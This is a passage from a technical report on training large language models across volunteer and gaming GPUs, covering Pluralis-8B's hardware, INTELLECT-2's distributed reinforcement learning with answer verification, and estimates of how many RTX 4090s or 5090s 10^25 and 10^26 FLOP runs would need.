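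The reference model also used the same 51 directions and the same sparse averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of slow, failing and departing nodes but not the effect of the two methods that made the run possible. Snewin cites Pluralis' earlier research as evidence that subspace networks perform about as well as standard models at around 8 billion parameters, and mentions a successful outside replication at 1 billion. Pluralis didn't train a standard model on the same data as Pluralis-8B, which would have settled the question for that model.

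The averaging may also have hurt training. The replicas of a stage drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved, which Avraham and colleagues take as a sign that averaging every 10 steps might work better. They also decided against adding nodes to the last stage, even though it was slowing the whole pipeline, because more replicas might have drifted further. This is another example of the replica penalty, with only 16 replicas.

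It's also hard to compare the finished model with others. Avraham and colleagues judge it by its training loss instead of benchmark scores, because they wanted to match conventional training and weren't trying to build a strong model. The run also ended early. Pluralis had set the learning rate, which controls the size of the optimiser's updates, to fall gradually over 154,900 steps, but training stopped at step 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls, so a shorter schedule would probably have given a lower loss.

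### Were these consumer GPUs?

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as "predominantly consumer GPUs". The description is true if workstation cards count as consumer hardware. If only gaming cards count, it is true of the list of participants but not of the cards connected at any given time.

| | All 330 contributor nodes | Connected in late May | Connected in late June |
|---|---|---|---|
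| RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 (gaming) | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| L40S (data centre) | 22% | 29% | 35% |
| RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 23% | about 22% | about 25% |

Gaming cards made up a larger share of all nodes than of connected nodes, which suggests they spent less time in the run than other cards. Their share also fell during the run, with the RTX 4090 dropping from 32% of connected nodes to 9%. By late June, the L40S was the most common card.

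The table leaves out Pluralis' own 44 nodes. Those in the first and last stages were each rated at 504 TFLOP/s, the same figure Avraham and colleagues give for the RTX PRO 6000, so they were probably workstation cards. Pluralis' nodes also seem to have done most of the computation. Each stage had to process about 41 texts per second, but 12 contributors at 80 texts per minute each could handle only 16 per second. That leaves about 60% of the work in the middle stages to Pluralis' four nodes there. The middle stages contain only about half of the model's parameters, so contributors did roughly a fifth of the run's arithmetic, and gaming cards about a tenth at most. These estimates are rough because the rate of 80 texts per minute is an average over nodes that stayed for very different lengths of time.

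Many of the gaming cards probably weren't in people's homes either. The median contributor had a download speed of 703 Mbit/s and 504 GB of main memory, which suggests a server rather than a gaming PC. Memory varied little with the type of card, so the gaming cards were often in such machines too. Avraham and colleagues don't say where the cards were, so this is an inference, but it fits Pluralis' description of its runs, which mentions rented cloud machines and small operators on GPU marketplaces alongside consumer cards at home.

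The entry requirements also favoured servers. Besides a fast connection, each node needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of main memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of graphics memory, but a typical gaming PC has 16 or 32 GB of main memory and couldn't have joined without an upgrade.

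## INTELLECT-2: generating answers for reinforcement learning

In the runs so far, nodes had to exchange gradients, activations or parameters throughout pretraining. AI companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and training makes the choices in its better answers more likely. Generating the answers is a large part of the work, and nodes can do it separately, without the exchanges that pretraining required. They download new weights (the model's parameters) occasionally and send back text, about 40 KB for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

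Prime Intellect tested this in spring 2025 with its INTELLECT-2 run, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The run used GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

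### Why generation suits gaming cards

Generating text takes about an eighth of the memory that training does. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, so at 16-bit precision its weights take 64 GB and fit on three RTX 4090s. Training it takes 512 GB, or 22 cards, not counting activations.

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the card has to read all the weights it holds. Memory bandwidth therefore often limits the speed. This helps gaming cards, which trail datacenter cards by less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. An RTX 4090 has a sixth of an H100's arithmetic speed but 30% of its memory bandwidth, and an RTX 5090 has 53% of the H100's bandwidth.

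A GPU uses more of its computing capacity when it generates many answers at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. But each unfinished answer takes up memory, because attention needs stored data about every earlier token. For INTELLECT-2, which has 64 layers, this data takes about 0.26 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for 10,000 tokens. Three RTX 4090s can hold the weights and only three such answers, while four can hold the weights and 12 answers. This fits the advice in Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, that a machine with four RTX 3090s (older gaming cards, also with 24 GB) was enough to take part. Prime Intellect also planned to give weaker machines problems with shorter answers.

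Very large models are harder to run on consumer GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8-bit precision, enough to nearly fill 28 RTX 4090s or 21 RTX 5090s. If the 28 cards are in different homes, every token must pass through all of them in turn. At 20 milliseconds per message, a token takes 0.56 seconds and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes over an hour and a half. The group can work on other answers in the meantime, but the weights may be several versions out of date by the time an answer is finished.

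### Training on slightly outdated answers

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team had already trained with reinforcement learning. A trusted cluster updated the weights, and outside contributors generated the answers. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. In each round, the nodes produced 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the cluster used these 4,096 answers for eight optimiser steps. Prime Intellect ran several experiments over two weeks, including a main run with target lengths of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and an earlier one with shorter answers.

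In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the nodes always use the newest weights, so they have to stop and wait for the cluster to train and for the new weights to arrive. Prime Intellect made the process asynchronous, so the nodes kept generating answers with older weights while the cluster trained on answers from a model two rounds behind. The current model can still learn from a correct answer produced by a slightly outdated one.

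The cluster sent the weights to relay servers, which passed them on to the nodes in pieces. Delivering 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. In the main run, another 29 minutes passed before enough checked answers were ready. The total of 43 minutes is almost exactly the length of two 21-minute training rounds, so a delay of two rounds was just enough to hide the wait.

Jaghouar and colleagues tested longer delays on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its rewards kept pace with ordinary training even with a delay of four rounds. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained well on answers up to 6 steps old but failed at 11. A step in ECHO-2 contains fewer updates than a round in INTELLECT-2, so this limit may not apply directly to INTELLECT-2.

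INTELLECT-2 was also prone to instability, though delay was only one possible cause. GRPO multiplies each score by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. For tokens in bad answers, the original formula puts no upper limit on this ratio, so a single token can cause a huge update. Prime Intellect capped the ratio at 4, which helped considerably, but the 32-billion-parameter models still became less stable as training went on.

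### New weights over a home connection

INTELLECT-2 produced new weights about every 22 minutes. Downloading these 62 GB takes 41 minutes on a 200 Mbit/s home connection and 83 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, so neither connection could keep up.

Song and colleagues give a formula for how much generating capacity a pool needs in this situation. If the cluster publishes new weights every κ rounds, each round takes T minutes and uses R answers, and delivery takes B minutes, the nodes together must generate at least

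κR / (κT − B)

answers per minute. The formula conservatively assumes that nodes generate nothing during delivery. With T = 22 and B = 41, publishing every round is impossible because the delivery never finishes in time. Publishing every third round leaves 25 of 66 minutes for generation, so the pool needs about 2.7 times as many cards as it would with instant delivery.

Sending only the weights that have changed nearly removes this overhead. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of 16-bit weights stay the same from one optimiser step to the next. Almost every weight in the optimiser's 32-bit copy changes at each step, but a 16-bit weight changes only once its 32-bit counterpart has moved by roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008,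 which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical 0.000003 per step.

The receiver ends up with exactly the same weights as it would from a full download. Miahi and Belilovsky cut a 14 GB download for a 7-billion-parameter model to 140 MB and tested the method over the public internet. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured changes of about 1% to 3% per step in several models, including 1.85% in one with 72 billion parameters, so the effect also occurs in large models.

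INTELLECT-2 made eight optimiser steps per round, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that up to 2% of weights change over that many steps. Sending only the changed weights would shrink INTELLECT-2's download to about 1.2 GB, or 50 seconds at 200 Mbit/s, and the pool would need only about 4% more cards than with instant delivery. A newcomer would still have to download the full model once, but that would take 41 minutes, far less than Pluralis-8B's seven-hour warm-up. Someone who lends their cards for eight hours a night could therefore do useful work for most of that time. If they leave early, the pool loses only their unfinished answers.

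### Checking answers from strangers

A contributor could save money by running a smaller model or returning invented text. To prevent this, INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC. While generating, each node records a compact fingerprint of the model's final activations every 32 tokens. A trusted computer then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Checking an answer this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the tokens are already known and so the model can process them in parallel. Recording the fingerprints slows a node by about 1%.

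TOPLOC tolerates the small numerical differences between types of GPU but detects weights at lower precision. Owners of gaming cards therefore can't substitute a 4-bit copy of INTELLECT-2, which would take only 16 GB and fit on a single RTX 4090.

A node could also generate the answer with a small model and use the correct model only to make the fingerprints. To detect this, the validators check the probability that the correct model assigns to each chosen token. They also reject answers that end at an improbable point, because a dishonest node could save work by stopping early. A fixed formula assigns the problems, so nodes can't pick easy ones.

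Nodes also marked their own answers. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe test only whether the reported rewards are within allowed bounds, so a node could apparently pass off a wrong answer as correct. This gap should be easy to close, because marking a mathematics answer again takes little compute. Checking generated answers is much simpler than checking a gradient or a pseudo-gradient, which has no single correct value that a validator can easily look up.

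### Which chips took part

No gaming card is known to have been used in INTELLECT-2. Jaghouar and colleagues say that contributors could use consumer cards, but the only hardware they mention in their results is "full H100 nodes". TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's CEO, says the run used H100s and A100s and that gaming cards would be used in the next one. This account is second-hand, but the average download speed of 590 Mbit/s also suggests servers. The 800 nodes may also have had few owners, since Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name, at least two of whom seem to be members of their own team.

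Gaming cards did take part in SYNTHETIC-2, a mid-2025 project that generated four million answers for later training but didn't train a model. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that the project used 1,253 GPUs over three days. Of these, 736 were H100s or H200s in servers, so at most 517 were gaming cards. Even if all 517 were RTX 4090s, they would have supplied only about a tenth of the pool's rated arithmetic speed.

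The project's largest model was DeepSeek-R1. Prime Intellect's launch post, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), says an RTX 4090 could hold one stage of such a model, but the company's later sample job for DeepSeek-R1 accepts only a server with eight H200s. The gaming cards may have been used mainly for the smaller models, two of which fit on a single 24 GB card. For models split across several nodes, the validators checked the final result and, if it failed, replayed the stages one by one to find the node at fault. Prime Intellect counted 37 false alarms in the four million answers, but that count doesn't show how much cheating went undetected.

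The best evidence for gaming cards comes from ECHO-2. In one set-up, Song and colleagues used 76 RTX 5090s over a wide-area network to generate answers while eight H100s did the training. The gaming cards accounted for about two-thirds of the total rated speed. They may not have been in people's homes, but the test shows that gaming cards can generate answers at a distance from the training cluster.

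### A small improvement on a strong model

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

INTELLECT-2 was barely better than the model it started from. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain in the first row is less than one problem. The model also didn't learn to keep to a requested answer length, which was one of the run's aims. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning. This is plausible, and rewards did rise during training, but the small gains make the run better evidence that the system worked than that it can produce large improvements.

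The run was also small. TBPN Digest puts its computing cost at roughly $100,000. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and 5–20% utilisation of a chip with an H100's rated speed. On those assumptions, $100,000 buys between 6 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP, at least 200 times less than 10^25 FLOP.

### How much of a frontier model's training this could cover

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the nodes generating answers used about 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster. Elsewhere they give the ratio as 4 to 1, which is the figure Epoch AI uses. A 4-to-1 ratio would mean that the pool did about 80% of the computation.

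This ratio is probably a better measure of the chips' capacity than of the useful arithmetic they did. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of generating it, so a ratio of 4.5 in arithmetic would mean generating 13 or 14 tokens for every one used in training. Prime Intellect discarded problems on which all 16 answers got the same reward, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Generation also keeps chips busy for longer than its FLOP count suggests. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that generation is routinely the most time-consuming part of large reinforcement learning systems.

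It's unclear how much of a frontier model's compute goes into reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, says that Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer 1.5, than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that the same is now true at frontier companies, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which shows how much later training can add but not how much compute it takes. Epoch AI considers the public data on scaling reinforcement learning limited.

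If reinforcement learning takes half of a model's compute and generation takes 80% of that, a pool could contribute up to 40% of the total. If reinforcement learning takes only a tenth, the pool's share falls to 8%.

No larger run with public contributors seems to have followed. Epoch AI still listed INTELLECT-2 as the largest of its kind in December 2025, and Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. The largest models tested in *ECHO-2* and *AuroraRL* had 32 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment that the company Gensyn describes in *Sharing is Caring* (2025) had thousands of community nodes, but each node trained its own model and shared only its answers, so the size of each model still depended on a single participant's hardware. Reinforcement learning can be spread out at much larger scale using machines that don't belong to volunteers. Ruan and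 colleagues note that Cursor used GPUs in three regions to train Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters.

A compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have about 290 billion parameters. Thirteen RTX 4090s could hold its weights at 8-bit precision, with a few more needed to hold unfinished answers. Updating the model would still take a cluster with at least 4.6 terabytes of memory, and someone would have to pretrain the model first.

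## A worked example: 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP on gaming cards

Pretraining a model with 10^25 FLOP would take about 35,000 RTX 4090s running continuously for 100 days. A 10^26 FLOP run would take about 350,000. These counts assume that splitting the work among many replicas does not make the model worse, which is unlikely. Adjusted for Epoch AI's estimate of this penalty, the counts rise to about 120,000 and 1.6 million cards.

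The totals below are this report's own calculations. They use the ratings in the cards' specifications and the figures for utilisation, compression and churn from Pluralis-8B.

### Counting the cards

At its dense 16-bit rating of 165.2 TFLOP/s and 20% utilisation, one RTX 4090 does 33 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 2.85 × 10^20 FLOP in 100 days. Dividing the training compute by that 100-day total gives the first row of this table.

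| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 100 days | 35,000 | 350,000 |
| RTX 5090, 100 days | 28,000 | 280,000 |
| RTX 4090, one year | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| RTX 5090, one year | 7,600 | 76,000 |
| RTX 4090, 100 days, 8 hours a day | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| RTX 5090, 100 days, 8 hours a day | 83,000 | 830,000 |

The RTX 5090 rows use the card's dense rating of 209.5 TFLOP/s, 27% above the RTX 4090's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports the same gap in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

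These rows are probably optimistic. Contributors' cards in Pluralis-8B averaged only about 29 TFLOP/s of useful work, with little difference between fast and slow cards. At that speed, the 10^25 run needs about 39,000 cards, whether they are RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s.

It's easy to pick the wrong rating. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* lists the card's half-precision speed as 165.2 TFLOP/s and, on the next line, "660.6 Tensor TFLOPS". The second number is an 8-bit rating, and using it would cut the count to 8,800 cards. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic is possible, and Epoch AI assumes it when estimating the throughput of a large Microsoft data centre. But published figures differ for the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed when it keeps running sums in 32 bits. The rental marketplace Vast.ai's *RTX 4090* page gives 660.6 TFLOP/s, while the hardware database entry *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs*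 gives 330.3. Faster arithmetic would help little because home upload speeds would soon become the limit.

### One model per card

The simplest pool would give every card its own small model and use DiLoCo to keep the copies in agreement. An RTX 4090 has room for 1.5 billion parameters. To use up 10^25 FLOP, a model of that size would have to train on

10^25 / (6 × 1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 tokens

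FineWeb, the collection of web text that includes Pluralis-8B's training text, has 15 trillion tokens, so the pool would have to go through it 74 times to reach 10^25 FLOP and 740 times to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Even unlimited new text wouldn't make this plan work, because a small model stops improving. By the corrected Chinchilla fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and infinite data is only about as good as a compute-optimal model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than INTELLECT-1 used. The run would waste nearly all of its 10^25 FLOP and would also have to synchronise 35,000 replicas.

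### Splitting the model

The compute-optimal model has 290 billion parameters for a 10^25 FLOP run and 910 billion for a 10^26 FLOP run. At 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations, one replica needs at least 193 cards with 24 GB each for the smaller model and 609 for the larger. With 32 GB RTX 5090s, the minimums are 145 and 457.

The 35,000 cards of the smaller run would therefore form about 181 replicas, and the 350,000 cards of the larger run about 575. In an Agora-style pool, each stage has that many interchangeable cards, and a text can pass through any one of them, so the replicas aren't fixed chains of cards.

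Moving the optimiser's data to the computer's main memory, as Agora does, cuts the memory each parameter needs on the card from 16 bytes to 4. A 24 GB card then holds 6 billion parameters, and a replica shrinks to 49 cards for the 10^25 FLOP run or 153 for the 10^26 FLOP run.

But each computer would then need 72 GB of main memory for the optimiser data alone. A gaming PC with 32 GB has room for the optimiser data of perhaps 2 billion parameters, so the smaller run's chain would shorten only from 193 cards to 145. For most home computers, the better use of this method is to leave 1.5 billion parameters on each card. These would take up 6 GB of graphics memory instead of 24, leaving 18 GB for activations.

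The extra time is small because the optimiser runs only once per step. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 405B with batches of 16 million tokens after the first 2.87 trillion tokens. With the same batch size, the 10^25 run has about 361,000 steps, one every 24 seconds. In each step, the card sends 3 GB of gradients to main memory, which takes about a tenth of a second. The processor then reads and rewrites 18 GB of optimiser data, which takes under a second if main memory runs at 50 GB/s.

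### Uploading the activations

Suppose the model is 16,384 numbers wide, like Llama 3 405B, and trains on texts of 4,096 tokens. The activations for one text take up 16,384 × 4,096 × 32 bits, or 2,147 Mbit. Pluralis' 100-fold compression shrinks them to 21.5 Mbit. The card sends the compressed activations forwards and a gradient of the same size backwards, so it uploads 43 Mbit per text.

Uploading 43 Mbit at 60 Mbit/s takes 0.72 seconds. Training 1.5 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, or 1.1 seconds on an RTX 4090 at 20% utilisation. The card can work on one text while it uploads another, so the connection is the limit only when the upload takes longer than 1.1 seconds, which happens below 43 / 1.1 ≈ 39 Mbit/s.

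Typical connections are close to this threshold. SpeedOf.Me's *state of internet speed h1 2026* (2026) gives an upload speed of 39 Mbit/s for desktop computers, based on people who tested their own connections. ISPreview reports a global average of 19.9 Mbit/s from the same study. The study's global median for downloads is lower than its figures for both desktops and phones, so the global numbers probably give more weight to countries with slow internet. At 19.9 Mbit/s, a card could reach only 10% utilisation, and the smaller run would need 68,000 cards. A 60 Mbit/s line allows at most 31%, or about 51 TFLOP/s, however fast the card is.

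These figures assume a pessimistic layout. A layer 16,384 numbers wide has about 3.2 billion parameters and needs 52 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so it doesn't fit on a gaming card. With layers about 11,000 wide, which do fit on an RTX 4090, each card would upload 29 Mbit per text and need only 26 Mbit/s. A pool could also keep the wide layers and move the optimiser data to main memory. Each card would then do twice as much work per message and need only 18 Mbit/s, but its owner's computer would need more than 39 GB of spare main memory.

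Downloads are 50% larger than uploads because Agora sends each card its original input a second time for the backward pass. In the 16,384-wide layout, each card must download at 58 Mbit/s, which most home connections in rich countries can support.

The traffic through Agora's central computers would be harder to handle. In the version that trained Pluralis-8B, every message goes through a trainer, so the organisers' machines would receive about 1.4 Tbit/s from 35,000 cards and send 2 Tbit/s. Pluralis' newer version would keep most of this traffic off those machines because cards send activations directly to one another.

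For a card with 1.5 billion parameters, Agora's averaging adds a burst of 2,400 Mbit every 20 steps. In the 10^25 run, where steps take 24 seconds, that averages only 5 Mbit/s. But the activations leave about 21 Mbit/s free on a 60 Mbit/s line, so each burst takes nearly two minutes, or about five steps. This is probably tolerable, since Avraham and colleagues saw averaging rounds last up to five steps in Pluralis-8B. In the 10^26 run, steps take only 7.6 seconds, so a burst would last about 15 steps, leaving about five before the next one begins.

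### Gradients from eleven steps ago

A long chain of home computers also takes a long time to process each text. Cards in Pluralis-8B's middle stages were busy 42–50% of the time, so 20% utilisation overall means a card runs at roughly 40% of its rated speed while it is working. At that speed, each card computes for 0.56 seconds per text and uploads for 0.72 seconds. Two messages, each with a delay of 20 milliseconds, bring the total to 1.3 seconds per card.

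Over 193 cards, this adds up to just over four minutes, even if the text never waits in a queue. But the pool has to complete a step every 24 seconds to finish in 100 days, so by the time a text's gradients reach the first stage, the model there has been updated about 11 times. In the 10^26 run, a text takes 13 minutes and its gradients are about 105 steps old.

Pluralis-8B didn't have this problem. It had 745 texts in progress at a time and 2,048 texts in a batch, so a text took about a third of a step. The larger pool would need at least 41,000 texts in progress to keep its cards busy, but a batch of 16 million tokens contains only 3,900.

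If the pool waited for every text in a batch before updating the model, the 10^25 run would take 2.9 years, at 361,000 steps of four minutes each, and the 10^26 run would take 29 years. Neither more cards nor a smaller model trained on more text would shorten either run. A model a quarter of the size has a quarter of the stages, so each step takes a quarter of the time, but it needs four times as many steps, so the total time stays the same.

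Larger batches would help, but an 11-fold increase would probably take the run well past the critical batch size, where extra data barely improves each step. It may be better to cut each text into pieces so that several cards can work on it at once. With pieces of 512 tokens, the delay in the smaller run would fall from 11 steps to about two, but the multiplications would be less efficient, and the shorter messages would make the 20-millisecond delays matter more.

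The remaining option is to train on outdated gradients. Streaming DiLoCo tolerated synchronised updates that arrived 10 steps late, but each replica's own gradients were always current. None of the internet runs described earlier tested anything close to an 11-step delay on every gradient, let alone a 105-step delay. The card counts in this example assume that one of these remedies works without extra compute.

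### More cards mean more replicas

Adding cards creates more replicas. Because of the replica penalty, more replicas require more training compute, which in turn requires more cards.

Epoch AI's naive rule multiplies the compute by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas. With R replicas, the penalty is therefore R^0.195, because 8^0.195 = 1.5. The smaller run starts with 181 replicas, which gives a penalty of 2.8 and raises the count to 97,000 cards. Those cards form 500 replicas, for which the penalty is 3.4. Repeating the calculation eventually gives a stable answer. It can also be found directly:

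R = R₀ × R^0.195, so R = R₀^1.24

Here R₀ is the number of replicas without a penalty. A 10^25 FLOP run needs 640 replicas, or about 120,000 cards, and the penalty is 3.5. A 10^26 FLOP run needs 2,700 replicas, or about 1.6 million cards, and the penalty is 4.7.

Waiting longer would use fewer card-days than adding cards. If the pool stayed at 35,000 cards, the penalty would stay at 2.8 and the run would take 276 days, or 9.7 million card-days, compared with 12.3 million for the larger pool. Finishing in one year would take about 25,000 cards for 10^25 FLOP and 330,000 for 10^26, including the penalty.

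If the model stays the same size, using the extra compute also requires more training data. The smaller run has to train on 20 trillion tokens, more than all of FineWeb, instead of 5.8 trillion. The larger run would need 85 trillion.

Fitting a replica on fewer cards makes the chain easier to keep running, but under this rule the run needs more cards in total. If every computer had enough main memory to bring a replica down to 49 cards, the 10^25 run would start with four times as many replicas. After the penalty, it would need about 170,000 cards rather than 120,000.

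A pool could avoid the penalty by synchronising fully after every step, but home connections are too slow for that. Each card would need to upload about 6 GB per step. Even with the 64-fold compression that Pluralis used in Node0-7.5B, these uploads would add 31 Mbit/s to the 39 Mbit/s for activations, for a total of 70 Mbit/s. The 10^26 run would need almost 140 Mbit/s.

No one knows how large the penalty would be. If 8 replicas need 1.26 times the compute, the value for the 2.4-billion-parameter model of Charles and colleagues, the 10^25 FLOP run needs about 67,000 cards and the 10^26 FLOP run about 780,000. If they need 2.2 times the compute, the value for the 35-million-parameter model in the same paper, the runs need 840,000 and 17 million cards.

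The lower value is the better estimate for large models, but the penalty in small-model tests with 128 replicas was far larger than the one calculated from Epoch AI's rule. With 640 replicas, each replica would also get only about six texts per step. All these measurements come from DiLoCo, but Agora averages parameters differently.

### Ten thousand departures a day

Contributors' nodes in Pluralis-8B stayed for 3.4 days on average. At that rate, a pool of 35,000 cards would have about 10,000 departures a day, or one every 8 seconds. A pool of 350,000 cards would have 100,000 a day, or more than one per second. The larger pools needed under Epoch AI's penalty would have about 36,000 and 480,000 departures a day, respectively.

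Data-centre runs are far more stable. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, which would come to 17 a day if scaled up to 35,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart, but that training still made progress more than 90% of the time and staff had to step in only three times.

Restarting the whole run after each failure becomes impractical at larger scale. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Since a full restart takes up to 10 minutes, the cluster would train only 44% of the time. They instead restart only the replica that contains the failed GPU while the others continue, which cuts the interruption to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training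 to 80%.

That remedy wouldn't be enough for home computers. A single chain of 193 cards would lose one every 25 minutes, and a chain of 609 would lose one every 8 minutes. If each loss stopped the chain for 10 minutes, the 193-card chain would run about 60% of the time and the 609-card chain would hardly run at all.

Replacing a card takes nearly four hours. The new card first downloads 18 GB of parameters and optimiser data, which takes 26 minutes at 92 Mbit/s, SpeedOf.Me's figure for desktop downloads. Under Agora's rules, it then spends 500 steps catching up, which takes 3.3 hours in the 10^25 run. With a card leaving every 25 minutes, about nine of the 193 positions would be empty at any given time.

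The chain would need an up-to-date spare for every stage, not just nine spares, because a card that holds stage 50 can't replace one that holds stage 120. That would double the chain to 386 cards. Even then, it would break about five times a day, whenever both cards for the same stage left within four hours of each other.

Sharing spares across the whole pool is much more efficient. If 181 cards hold each stage, one departure slows that stage by about half a percent. On average, eight replacements per stage would be catching up at any time. Because the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run, the pool needs enough spares to cover the worst-hit of its 193 stages, which would typically be short about 17 cards. Adding 17 spares per stage takes 9% more cards, or about 3,300.

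For comparison, *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping 4 spare servers for 60 working ones, or 7%, although hardware failed only about once a week. Those spares were quicker to bring in because each could load any part of the model from the latest saved copy.

The 9% covers only independent departures. Home computers would also leave in groups, for example when people in one country come home and start playing games. Something similar happened in Pluralis-8B, when many nodes left at once around step 40,000. This would be less of a problem for a pool spread across time zones, but the delays between its cards would be longer.

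The pool would also need 10,000 new or returning cards every day. Avraham and colleagues recorded 107 joins on their busiest day and limited the rate because every newcomer disturbs the nodes' shared directory. Downloads by the joining cards would total about 185 TB a day, a steady 17 Gbit/s from the organisers' storage.

Cards that are available only eight hours a night would spend nearly half of that time catching up, so the 10^25 run would need about 200,000 cards instead of the 105,000 in the first table. The 10^26 run has shorter steps, so 500 steps pass in about an hour, and the number of cards needed rises from 1.05 million to 1.3 million.

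### Which assumption matters most

The base case is a pool of RTX 4090s at 20% utilisation, online around the clock for 100 days. It assumes 16 bytes per parameter, 100-fold compression, batches of 16 million tokens, no spares and no replica penalty. Every other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Base case | Changed to | Cards for 10^25 FLOP | Cards for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
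| Base case | | | 35,000 | 350,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 31%, the most a 60 Mbit/s upload allows | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 10%, the most a 20 Mbit/s upload allows | 68,000 | 680,000 |
| Duration | 100 days | one year | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Time online | 24 hours a day | 8 hours a day, including catching up | 200,000 | 1.3 million |
| Spares | none | enough for independent departures | 38,000 | 360,000 |
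| Compute penalty at 8 replicas | none | 1.26 | 67,000 | 780,000 |
| Compute penalty at 8 replicas | none | 1.5 (Epoch AI) | 120,000 | 1.6 million |
| Compute penalty at 8 replicas | none | 2.2 | 840,000 | 17 million |

The replica penalty affects the number of cards needed more than any other assumption. Between its lowest and highest measured values, that number changes 12-fold for the 10^25 FLOP run and 22-fold for the 10^26 FLOP run. The penalty is also among the least tested assumptions, since no published comparison uses close to 640 replicas.

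## What the runs would cost

In 2023, an RTX 4090 gaming card had a list price of $1,599, while an A100, the data-centre accelerator probably used to train GPT-4, cost about $15,000. The RTX 4090 was also rated slightly faster, at 660.6 trillion operations per second against 624. On those numbers, a pool of gaming cards could supply the arithmetic used to train GPT-4 for about a tenth of the price.

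However, those ratings are for 8-bit arithmetic. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 does 312 TFLOP/s, nearly twice the RTX 4090's 165.2, so the 4090 was about five times cheaper per TFLOP/s, not ten. It was only 2.5 times cheaper per TFLOP/s than an H100 at about $24,000.

Much of the remaining price gap reflects the A100's better memory and communication, though scarcity and NVIDIA's dominance of the market probably raised its price too. The A100 has 80 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB on the gaming card, and twice the memory bandwidth. Its links to other chips carry 600 GB/s instead of 64 GB/s. Without these features, a pool of gaming cards needs long pipelines and gets less work out of each card.

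### Two early comparisons

In *FusionAI*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated that 50 RTX 3080s, gaming cards with 10 GB of memory, could match the throughput of four H100s. They divided BERT-Large, a 24-layer language model, into 50 stages and calculated how long the cards would take to run it. They didn't build the pool, and the estimate covers only the forward pass.

The result follows almost directly from the ratings, because 50 RTX 3080s have a combined 2,975 TFLOP/s and the four H100s have 3,024. Slow links matter little if the pipeline stays full. The first batch has to pass through every stage, but after that a batch finishes each time the slowest stage is done. If each of the 50 stages takes one second, 512 batches take 50 + 511 = 561 seconds, which is 91% of the ideal speed.

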